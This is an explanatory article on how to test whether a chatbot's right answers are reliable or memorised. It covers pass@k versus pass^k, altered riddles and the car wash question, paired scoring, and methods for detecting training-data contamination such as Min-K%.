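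### Right once and right every time

Researchers have two measures for these different standards. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If the chatbot that was right 7 times out of 10 has a true rate of 70%, its chance of being right at least once in four attempts (pass@4) is 1 − 0.3^4, or 99.2%. Its chance of being right all four times (pass^4) is 0.7^4, or 24%. The small sample leaves even more uncertainty about pass^4 than about the true rate. If the true rate is between 40% and 89%, pass^4 is between 3% and 63%.

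The formulas hold for one question at a time, and they give wrong results when used with an average over questions of different difficulty. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on 119 cases from xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with three attempts at each. In one version of the test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22.1% of attempts. With that average, the formulas predict that it would solve 53% of the cases at least once and 1% of them all three times. The real figures were 38.7% and 5.9%, because the model was fairly dependable on a few cases and consistently failed on many others.

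The xiangqi study also shows why a claim about ability needs many questions as well as many repeats. When the researchers drew random sets of ten cases, Gemini's average success rate on a set mostly fell between 3.3% and 43.3%. In about half of the sets, there was no case that Gemini solved all three times.

A stronger model can differ from a weaker one largely in how consistently it solves the same problems. In the fault-finding study, the stronger model, Sol, solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more of the cases at least once than the weaker model, Luna. But Sol solved just 7–8% of cases in some runs and failed them in others, compared with 32–36% for Luna. So if a newer version suddenly gets a question right, the older version may have already been getting it right occasionally.

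### The odds on Smith's seven questions

Smith reported seven questions that GPT-3 answered badly on 18 March 2022 and well on 19 March. Chance could explain this if GPT-3 was the same on both days. Suppose it had a fixed probability p of answering any of his questions well. It would then answer all seven well on the second day with probability p^7. Smith would have had to ask about 7/(1 − p) questions on the first day to collect seven failures.

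| Chance of a good answer | All seven good on the second day | Questions needed to find seven failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 14 |
| 70% | 8% | 23 |
| 80% | 21% | 35 |
| 90% | 48% | 70 |

If the chatbot had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, Smith could have found his seven failures in a few minutes, but the chance of seven correct answers on the second day would have been less than 1 in 100. If it had a 90% chance, the second day's result would be unremarkable, but he would have had to try about 70 questions to find seven failures and leave out about 63 correct answers. The strength of his evidence therefore depends on how many questions he tried. If he tried only the seven, and p is the chance of a correct answer, the probability of seven failures followed by seven successes is (1 − p)^7 × p^7, which is never more than 1 in 16,384.

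The table assumes the questions were equally hard. If they were not, the ones that failed were probably harder than average, and seven successes the next day were less likely than the table shows, which would strengthen Smith's case a little. But the table also overstates his case by counting the two questions about the cat, where only GPT-3's reasons had been poor. Without those two, the second day's successes have a probability of 3% at the 50% rate and 59% at the 90% rate. At the 90% rate, Smith would have needed only about 50 questions to find his five failures.

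A change of model explains Smith's second day better than chance alone. If a newer version answered each question well 95% of the time, it would get all seven right 70% of the time. That is about 90 times the probability under chance if the success rate per question was 50%, but only about 1.5 times if the rate was 90%. A targeted fix of those seven questions would make seven good answers just as likely, though. The retest is therefore decent evidence that something had changed overnight, but it can't show whether OpenAI had replaced the model or repaired the answers.

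Smith could have distinguished a better model from one whose failures someone had repaired by writing twenty questions, asking a random ten on the first day, and asking all twenty on the second. A better model should do well on all twenty, whereas someone repairing the failures they had seen would have improved only the answers to the ten questions Smith had already asked.

Smith also needed to retest the questions GPT-3 had answered well, for the reason Davis and Marcus gave. Suppose that GPT-3 has a 50% chance on each of 14 questions and fails seven on the first day. On the second day it will get three or four of those seven right by luck, but it will fail about as many of the seven it passed, so its total score will stay near seven. Asking each question repeatedly would also have helped. If Smith had asked one question ten times on each day and the number of good answers had risen from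 two to nine, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues), published on 24 November 2026, is the most thorough test of this kind so far. It gave 18 models from leading developers 544 elementary questions to find out how many they get right every time. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

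The researchers first put together 500 trial questions from chatbot mistakes shared on social media, other public lists of failures, and elementary-level exams. They used these to identify 23 separate skills, such as counting objects or following an instruction that forbids something. Then they wrote new questions, called seeds, so that no model could have been trained on them. Each seed had to test one skill, be easy to explain, and be solvable without expert knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. In May and June 2026, the researchers tried each seed four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once.

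Many questions that models usually get right can meet that last condition. If all five models answered a seed correctly 95% of the time, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one mistake in the 20 attempts. The condition also excludes questions that models never get wrong, so the exam's scores don't show how often a chatbot slips on everyday questions, much as Smith's seven questions didn't show GPT-3's overall success rate. The researchers did avoid his other problem by taking fresh samples for the scores instead of counting the attempts used to select the seeds.

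The final exam covers 20 skills and has 136 families of four questions. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes a family as a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The researchers asked each model every question six times, with no system prompt, web search or code. Under the main score, family pass^4, a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

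The published scores are not whole numbers of families (92.4% of 136 is about 125.7), so the researchers seem to have given partial credit. The usual way to get a four-attempt score from six attempts is to calculate the fraction of all possible choices of four that contain no mistake. With one mistake in six attempts, that is 5 out of 15, so a model with one mistake in its 24 answers to a family would get a third of the credit.

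The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and all five solved every family at least once. On average, they solved 85.8% of families every time, a measure called family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. According to Faisal, Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The researchers use the term Family Reliability Gap for the difference between the share of families a model solves at least once and the share it solves every time. The gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

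Astra's mistakes were clustered, like Gemini's successes at xiangqi. It got 97.8% of single attempts right. If every answer independently had a 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would have got 16 in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978^16), but it did so 92.4% of the time. So it made most of its mistakes on a few families and was almost perfectly reliable on the rest. Its average therefore doesn't show how reliable it is on a particular question, and a tester who wants to know that has to repeat the question.

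The results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models. At least three of four human raters had answered each seed correctly, but their average on a single attempt was 90.8%. Astra's 97.8% is higher, though it covers the variations as well as the seeds. Comparing consistency would require people to answer the same questions several times, but they would remember the questions.

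Mistakes in seeing accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The total is high partly because 316 of the 544 questions include a picture. But models also made about twice as many mistakes per picture question as per text question, or more if some of their other mistakes were on picture questions too. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Most trick questions people type into a chatbot contain no picture, so the exam's overall scores probably understate how reliable the leading models are on them.

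### What a consistent answer leaves open

A model that has memorised an answer can give it every time, and so can a coded rule or a staff member with a script. A hundred correct answers may therefore be no better than one at showing whether the answer came from one of these sources or from the model's general ability.

The wording of the replies provides a little more evidence. When a model repeats a long reply word for word at a high temperature, it must be assigning nearly all the probability to those words, as it would with a memorised passage. Repetition of a short reply is much weaker evidence of memorisation. One of Gelman's readers, for example, kept getting a reply about grape juice that mostly repeated the question with a "no" in front, and a model could easily settle on that without having seen it before.

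If the substance of the answer varies under fixed conditions, a coded rule with one set reply is not producing it. Such variation doesn't rule out fine-tuning or memorisation, because these only make the right words more probable.

Repetition is more informative in Humanity's First Exam because its questions were new and come in groups of four. A model that had somehow memorised a seed question could repeat the answer on all four attempts, but it would still have to give twelve correct answers to the three other questions, which it had not seen.

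## Change the question and see whether the answer follows

Repeating a question can't show whether the chatbot remembered the answer or worked it out, so the tester has to change the question. The chatbot's answer should change if the correct answer changes and stay the same if it doesn't.

### Four kinds of variant

A convenient example is the surgeon riddle, which *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) put to models and people. A father and son are in a road accident. The father dies, and the son goes to hospital, where the surgeon sees him and calls him "my son". The familiar answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

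| Kind of variant | The surgeon riddle, changed | Expected answer | What a pass counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | A boy survives the crash that killed his father. The surgeon due to operate says, "That's my child." | His mother | A copy of the exact text |
| New names and numbers | A father and two daughters fall from a ski lift, and he dies. The rescue pilot says, "Those are my girls." | Their mother | Memory of this one story |
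| A small change that reverses the answer | The boy's mother was in the car with him, and she dies. The surgeon says, "That's my son." | His father | One fixed answer |
| Trick removed | The surgeon, who is the boy's father, says, "That's my son." How are they related? | Father and son | A habit of looking for a trick |

Rewording the question is the easiest change to make and now the least informative. A famous riddle appears on the web in many wordings, so a model can learn the answer without depending on any one of them. Recent models also handle changes of form well. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) made graded changes to 100 school arithmetic problems and found that changes of wording and format had little effect on the stronger models. *INDUCTION* (2026) replaced every symbol in 30 logic problems with a nonsense word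 such as "Blorp". Gemini 3 went from 12 correct to 10 and GPT-5.2 from 20 to 22, differences that could easily be due to chance.

Changing the names and numbers in a question is a better test when the answer depends on them, as in arithmetic. The answer to the surgeon riddle doesn't depend on them, so a model that has learned "the professional is the mother" will pass the ski-lift version without following the story.

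The last two kinds are the most useful because they make the remembered answer wrong. They overlap, since removing the trick from a question with two possible answers also reverses the answer, but they differ in what the chatbot has to notice. If the mother dies instead of the father, the chatbot still has to work out who the surgeon could be. But if the question states that the surgeon is the father, there is nothing to work out, so a chatbot that answers "his mother" must be responding to the question's resemblance to the riddle.

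### The famous answer to an altered riddle

Giving the famous answer to an altered question is the typical sign of a memorised riddle. One good example from *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) alters the old river-crossing puzzle, in which a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across one at a time without leaving the goat alone with the wolf or the cabbage. In the altered version, his boat has three separate, secure compartments, so he can take everything in one trip. A chatbot that starts by taking the goat across and coming back for the wolf is solving the old puzzle.

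The other example alters the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door and offers a switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, from 1/3 to 2/3. In the altered version, the host opens nothing and asks whether the contestant would rather have door 2. Each door has a 1/3 chance, so switching makes no difference. A chatbot that recommends switching is probably repeating the answer to the original.

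In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, and 100 adults answered six questions each.

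| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a clever reinterpretation. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is what one would expect if memory of the original interfered.

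Fascendini and colleagues conclude that current models lack the flexibility to tell which kind of reasoning a question needs, but their own results show this is too broad, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than people on both halves of the test. They also ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, so the scores are for quick answers. And many of the altered riddles still end by asking how this is possible, even when there is nothing to explain, as with a cowboy who arrives on Friday and leaves on Monday. A reader could reasonably take the phrase as a hint that there is a trick.

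A model could also fail an altered puzzle because it can't do the reasoning. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by making 97 well-known puzzles trivial with the smallest possible edits. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour, and proving it takes some ingenuity. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions.

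Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the easy versions, keeping the logic but changing the setting, for example to football fans who change their allegiance when they meet. Every model did better on these copies than on the easy versions that resembled famous puzzles. The models could therefore do at least some of the reasoning, and the resemblance was part of what stopped them. Similarly, *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which made 149 altered versions of 25 classic logic puzzles, found that models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions.

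### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Unlike the surgeon riddle, the question was new, so at first no model could have learned its answer from copies on the web.

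Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service, put the question to 53 models. It used no system prompt and made each model choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models chose "drive" when asked once. Opper then asked each model ten more times.

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
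|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, was one of the 11 that were right the first time. It argued that walking burns calories, that producing the food to replace them uses energy, and that walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. In the ten repeats it made the same argument but concluded every time that the user should walk.

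For comparison, the survey firm Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but by the published scores it was 46. Even that count includes GPT-5, which answered correctly in seven of ten trials, and ten trials are too few to distinguish its success rate from 71.5%. The figures also measure different things, since the human figure is the share of people who answered correctly when asked once, while a model's figure is how often that same model answered correctly.

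Opper has a commercial interest in the result, because its article recommends the company's tools for supplying models with examples and background. But the company published its prompt and the data from every run, so others can check the scores.

### How a system prompt can change the answer

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, noticed that an interview-coaching program called InterviewMate said "drive" when chatbots were saying "walk". Its system prompt included STAR (situation, task, action, result), a template job candidates use to structure their answers. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested the parts of such a prompt separately on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking 20 times with each part whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away.

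| System prompt | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "You are an expert advisor" | 0 |
| Advisor, plus facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 6 |
| Advisor, plus the STAR template | 17 |
| Advisor, template and facts | 19 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 |

The template doesn't mention cars. According to Jo, it works by making the model write down the task before recommending anything. Once the model has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, it is likely to recommend driving. It described the task that way in all 17 correct replies, while in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there.

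In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) put the same template inside InterviewMate's current system prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user's profile and 6 of 20 with another's. With the short prompt alone, it was right in 20 of 20, and then in 100 of 100 in a check. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state its conclusion first. In a separate trial, one reply began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the template and concluded that the car had to be there.

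Jo therefore withdrew the suggestion that the first study had validated InterviewMate's prompt. The follow-up didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so it is unclear how much of the perfect score came from the template and how much from the newer model. The two studies show testers that a pass or a failure can depend on the system prompt as well as the model. An operator who added a few lines about method, without mentioning car washes, could turn a system that always fails into one that usually passes.

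Neither study included a question whose right answer was "walk", so a prompt that simply made the model recommend driving more often would have produced the same scores.

### What "The Model Says Walk" found

A model might answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. To find out which, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Model Says Walk* whether the answer changes when the car no longer has to be there.

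Their most detailed experiment used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: five from the Qwen family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Because they ran these models themselves, they could read off the probabilities directly instead of sampling replies. They put "Final:" at the start of the model's reply and calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

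A positive score means the model favours walking, and a negative score means it favours driving. The test used six phrasings each of three questions, about a car wash 100 metres away, a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away. Six of the seven models favoured walking on every phrasing of the car wash question, and across all three questions they together got 9 of 108 prompts right. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving on all six car wash phrasings and got 16 of its 18 prompts right across the three questions.

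Li and colleagues then varied the distance, using 14 values from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense for short distances and driving for long ones. They reasoned that if a model understood that the car has to be at the car wash, its car wash score should stay below zero and roughly constant, because distance is irrelevant.

No model's score followed that pattern. In all seven, including GPT-OSS-120B, the car wash curve had the same shape as the coffee curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Having to wash the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, as if it were one more consideration to weigh against the distance.

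| At 10 metres | Coffee shop | Car wash | Effect of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.0 |

If the scores are converted to probabilities and the only choices are "walk" and "drive", GPT-OSS-120B has a 71% chance of answering "walk" for a coffee shop 10 metres away and an 11% chance for the car wash. Qwen3-32B has a more than 99% chance of answering "walk" for either. Yet changing the destination to the car wash shifted Qwen3-32B's score slightly more than GPT-OSS-120B's. The models differed mainly in how much they favoured walking to begin with, and GPT-OSS-120B got the question right because its preference for walking was weak.

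A flat curve is a strict standard, because a model could reasonably recommend driving at every distance and still be more confident at 5 kilometres than at 50 metres. A high correlation shows only that two curves rise and fall together, not how steeply. But GPT-OSS-120B's success also did not carry over to other tests. When Opper asked it ten times, it was right only once. On Li and colleagues' wider set of questions in which some object had to be at the destination, 31.7% of its written answers were right, the second-lowest score of 14 models.

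### Scoring questions in pairs

Developers of the best-known chatbots don't publish their models' parameters, so Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a test that needs only the chatbots' replies. It has 100 pairs of questions about everyday choices. In one version of each pair, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option, and in the other, a small edit removes that requirement. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the sensible choice, because a person can carry a lamp. In July 2026, they asked ten models each question seven times.

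Let p_A be how often a model chooses the demanding option, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and p_R how often it still chooses that option when the requirement is gone. Li and colleagues call the difference selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always says "drive" gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always says "walk" gets 0 − 0 = 0.

| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
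| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered every question where the requirement applied, so an ordinary test would have ranked it first. It came fourth of the ten models on the paired score because it also applied requirements that had been removed. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a real requirement. The human figure is slightly inflated, since Li and colleagues used the same people's answers to decide which questions to keep.

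Questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. The models chose the demanding option on 73% of these, compared with 92% or more on every other type. GPT-5.4 chose it on 47%.

Paired scoring also makes prompt fixes look less impressive. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including one that asked the model to break the goal into steps, much as STAR does. Only one of the twelve combinations produced an improvement they could distinguish from chance, a 0.04 rise in S. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. On DeepSeek R1 it hardly changed p_A, but S fell from 0.84 to 0.53 because the model began applying requirements everywhere. Li and colleagues didn't test Jo's template itself. It may do better, but finding out would require testing it on questions where the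 answer is "walk".

### Eight variants of the car wash question

A tester can apply the same idea to a single question. In the set below, "drive" is correct for four variants and "walk" for the other four, so a chatbot that always gives the same answer gets exactly half right. The last two columns show the expected answers from a chatbot that always says "drive" and from one that has memorized the answer to the original question but bases its other answers on distance.

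| Question | Correct | Always "drive" | Remembers only the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| 1. New wording: My car is filthy, and there's a car wash 50 metres down the road. Do I go on foot or take the car? | Drive | Drive | Either |
| 2. New wording: Walk or drive? The car needs a wash, and the place that does it is 50 metres from here. | Drive | Drive | Either |
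| 3. New names and numbers: Priya wants a garage to change the oil in her van, which is outside her house. The garage is 80 metres away. Should she walk or drive? | Drive | Drive | Walk |
| 4. New names and numbers: Tom wants a workshop to respray the lorry in his yard. The workshop is 120 metres away. Should he walk or drive? | Drive | Drive | Walk |
| 5. Answer reversed: My only car is at the car wash, ready to collect. I'm at home, 3 kilometres away. Should I walk or drive there? | Walk | Drive | Drive |
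| 6. Answer reversed: I'm washing my car outside my house and need a sponge from a shop 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | Walk | Drive | Walk |
| 7. Trick removed: I want to buy a gift card from the car wash, which is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | Walk | Drive | Walk |
| 8. Trick removed: I want a coffee, and the café is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | Walk | Drive | Walk |

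The total score isn't enough to tell the two faulty chatbots apart, because the one that always says "drive" gets four out of eight and the one that remembers only the original gets between three and five. The tester has to look at which variants each chatbot got wrong.

If the chatbot gets all eight right, its answers are changing correctly with the question. That is good evidence of a general ability rather than a stored answer, at least for questions about where a vehicle has to be. It doesn't rule out that a person is answering live, or that a developer trained the model on many pairs of this kind.

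If the chatbot answers "drive" on every variant, it isn't using the purpose of the trip. The cause could be a clumsy targeted fix or the general preference for the demanding option that Li and colleagues found. Variants 7 and 8 help to distinguish these, because a fix tied to the words "car wash" would affect the answer about the gift card but not the one about the coffee, whereas a general preference for driving would affect both.

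In the remaining pattern, the chatbot gets the original right but tells Priya and Tom to walk. Its success is limited to the familiar question, perhaps because that question was in its training data or because someone fixed that one answer. Variant 5 is especially useful here because the remembered answer and the long distance both suggest driving, so only a chatbot that keeps track of where the car is will say "walk".

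The variants with the answer "walk" also provide much stronger evidence under Bayes' rule. Suppose an able model gets each variant right 90% of the time, while a model with a fixed habit says "drive" 95% of the time. A correct "walk" is then 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely to come from the able model. The able model is slightly less likely than the other to give a correct "drive" (0.9/0.95), so more questions with that answer would never expose the habit.

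Real results will be less tidy, so the tester should ask each variant at least ten times in separate conversations. Whoever grades the replies shouldn't see the answer to the original. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a description of the original requirement and had it grade some replies, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered versions as wrong. Given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it made no mistakes on any version. The tester should also write new variants instead of copying these, because published ones can end up in a chatbot's training data.

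### From arithmetic in base nine to current models

Researchers were altering questions this way well before the car wash question. In 2023 some began using counterfactual tasks, which keep a familiar procedure but change one of its rules. For example, 27 + 14 is 41 in ordinary arithmetic but 42 in base nine, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. A model that has only memorised ordinary sums will still answer 41. *BRAINTEASER* (2023) tested models on riddles, reworded copies of them, and copies that moved the same logic to a new setting.

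GSM-Symbolic, released in 2024, did this on a larger scale. It turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and the paper concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The other changes may still be real, since 100 original questions are too few to reveal a small one. But the study undermines the sweeping conclusion people drew from GSM-Symbolic.

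Newer models do well when a change doesn't affect the logic, as the best scores on Humanity's First Exam show. They are less dependable when a change makes the familiar answer wrong, or when a question hides an impossible condition. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests included figures that made them look like calculation problems. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, refused and explained the problem 54.8% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. The results overstate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong model had already got wrong.

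The models usually knew the relevant fact. Wu and colleagues took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and asked about the fact on its own. More than 90% of the answers were correct. A general instruction to check whether a plan was feasible also raised scores a good deal. But every request in the test was impossible, so the result doesn't show whether the instruction also made models object to plans that would work.

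All of these results on altered and impossible questions come from models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the newest models may not fail at the same rates. In two undated polls by Opper, GPT-5.5, a fairly recent model, still got the car wash question wrong, answering "walk" in both, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered "drive" in both.

### Other reasons for failing a variant

A failed variant is evidence that an ability is narrow or uneven, but it doesn't show what caused the success on the original. Smith took GPT-3's failure on the match and the box as a sign of a hand-written answer, and the open-weight models are a clear counterexample. Qwen3-8B preferred driving on four of the six phrasings of the tyre question, two of the six about petrol and none of the six about the car wash. Li and colleagues ran a fixed copy of the model on their own computers and read its probabilities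 directly, so nobody could have corrected some answers and not others. The model's preference for walking and its response to the purpose of the trip were close enough in strength for the wording to determine which was stronger.

Variants can also be harder than the original, as with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. The best safeguard is a control question, like the one about football fans, that has the same logic and difficulty as the variant but doesn't resemble the famous question. If a chatbot solves the control and fails the variant, difficulty is an unlikely explanation. Another check is to ask several people to answer both versions. CORE-100 also kept the two versions of each question within two words of each other in length.

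People fail trick questions too, and more than a quarter of those Rapidata asked would have walked to the car wash. A tester who wants to claim that a chatbot is worse than people therefore has to give people the same variants under similar conditions. Human mistakes matter less for finding the source of an answer, because someone who has heard the surgeon riddle before may also answer "his mother" too quickly, from memory, when the story has changed.

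Some questions have more than one good answer. The surgeon in the original riddle could be the boy's second father, and a car owner might walk to the car wash to see whether there is a queue. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but some alternatives made sense, so they counted those as correct too. Li and colleagues kept a question only if at least four out of five people agreed on the answer to each version. They dropped a question that assumed a jeweller couldn't replace a watch battery, because many can, and another that assumed household bleach was no use in a swimming pool. A tester with only eight variants can do much the same by showing them to five friends first.

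## Test whether the question was in the training data

Variants of a question can suggest that it was in the training data, but they can't confirm it. A tester can check for contamination more directly with whatever access the developer allows. A few developers publish a model's training data, and others let outsiders see the probabilities the model assigns to words, but most of the best-known chatbots provide only replies.

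Researchers designed most of these methods for benchmarks, which are fixed, widely used sets of test questions for comparing models. A benchmark gives the tester hundreds or thousands of chances to notice that test questions leaked into the training data, while a single trick question gives only one.

### Searching the training text

A tester who has the training data can search it for the question. Developers run similar searches before training to remove test questions, usually by looking for shared runs of words. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) lists several of their rules. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted a question as leaked if any run of 13 words from it appeared in the training data. For its 2022 model PaLM, Google required 70% of the question's eight-word runs to appear.

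These rules miss rewordings. "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" has 12 words, so under the 13-word rule even an exact copy counts only if a neighbouring word matches too. The variant that begins "My car is filthy" has the same answer for the same reason, but shares no run of more than two words with the original. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed that paraphrases and translations easily get past such filters. Using a language model to compare the content instead, they found that 8–18% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, overlapped with widely used training datasets.

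In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a larger search on the public training data of Olmo 3. They converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the training texts closest to each test question. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. The search covered all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the earlier training text.

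Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one duplicate of this kind, as did 76% of the problems from the contest site Codeforces. No standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for a late stage of training. Olmo's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic and have since fixed the error.

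Duplicates can also raise scores on questions that never leaked. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. With duplicates as rare as they are in real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy still rose by 10 to 11 points on the half it hadn't trained on. Accuracy didn't rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those, so they were a poor check. So a model can pass a new variant of a question because it trained on many very similar questions, without having a broader ability.

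Searches for word runs give false alarms when a question quotes a common source. SQuAD, a reading test, uses passages from Wikipedia, so a passage can be in the training data without the question about it. Unrelated texts also often share phrases. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that, on average, about a third of the seven-word runs in Wikipedia articles outside a training set still appeared in that set. Searches by meaning depend on the judge that decides whether two items match. In a hand-checked sample, the judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates, but it missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which one task contained the other.

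If the training data is secret, the tester can search the web for the question, since text on the open web is probably in that data. *BenchMarker* (2026) automates this by having GPT-5 read Google's results for each question. Human judges agreed with 86% of the leaks it flagged. It missed many others, partly because the version of Google search available to programs returns only some of the public results. Models tended to score higher on the leaked questions, but this doesn't prove that the leaks helped, because easy questions may be copied more often. On Codeforces, for example, easier problems were more likely to have duplicates.

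### The least probable words

With an open-weight model, a tester can compute the probability of each word in a text. A text the model was trained on should be more probable than one it wasn't. Tests based on this idea are called membership tests.

A well-known one is Min-K%, from Shi and colleagues. It ignores most of the text and looks only at the least probable tokens, because an unfamiliar text is likely to contain a few words that the model would hardly ever have predicted. If E is the set containing the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

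Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens in E. Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best. In a text of ten tokens, the score then uses the lowest two. If their probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05, the score is (−2.30 − 3.00)/2 = −2.65. If they are 0.01 and 0.001, it is (−4.61 − 6.91)/2 = −5.76. The first text is more likely to have been in the training data.

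Shi and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia articles about events, half of them written before 2017 and half after the start of 2023, too late for the models to have seen them. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% averaged 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the average over all tokens, and both did better on longer texts.

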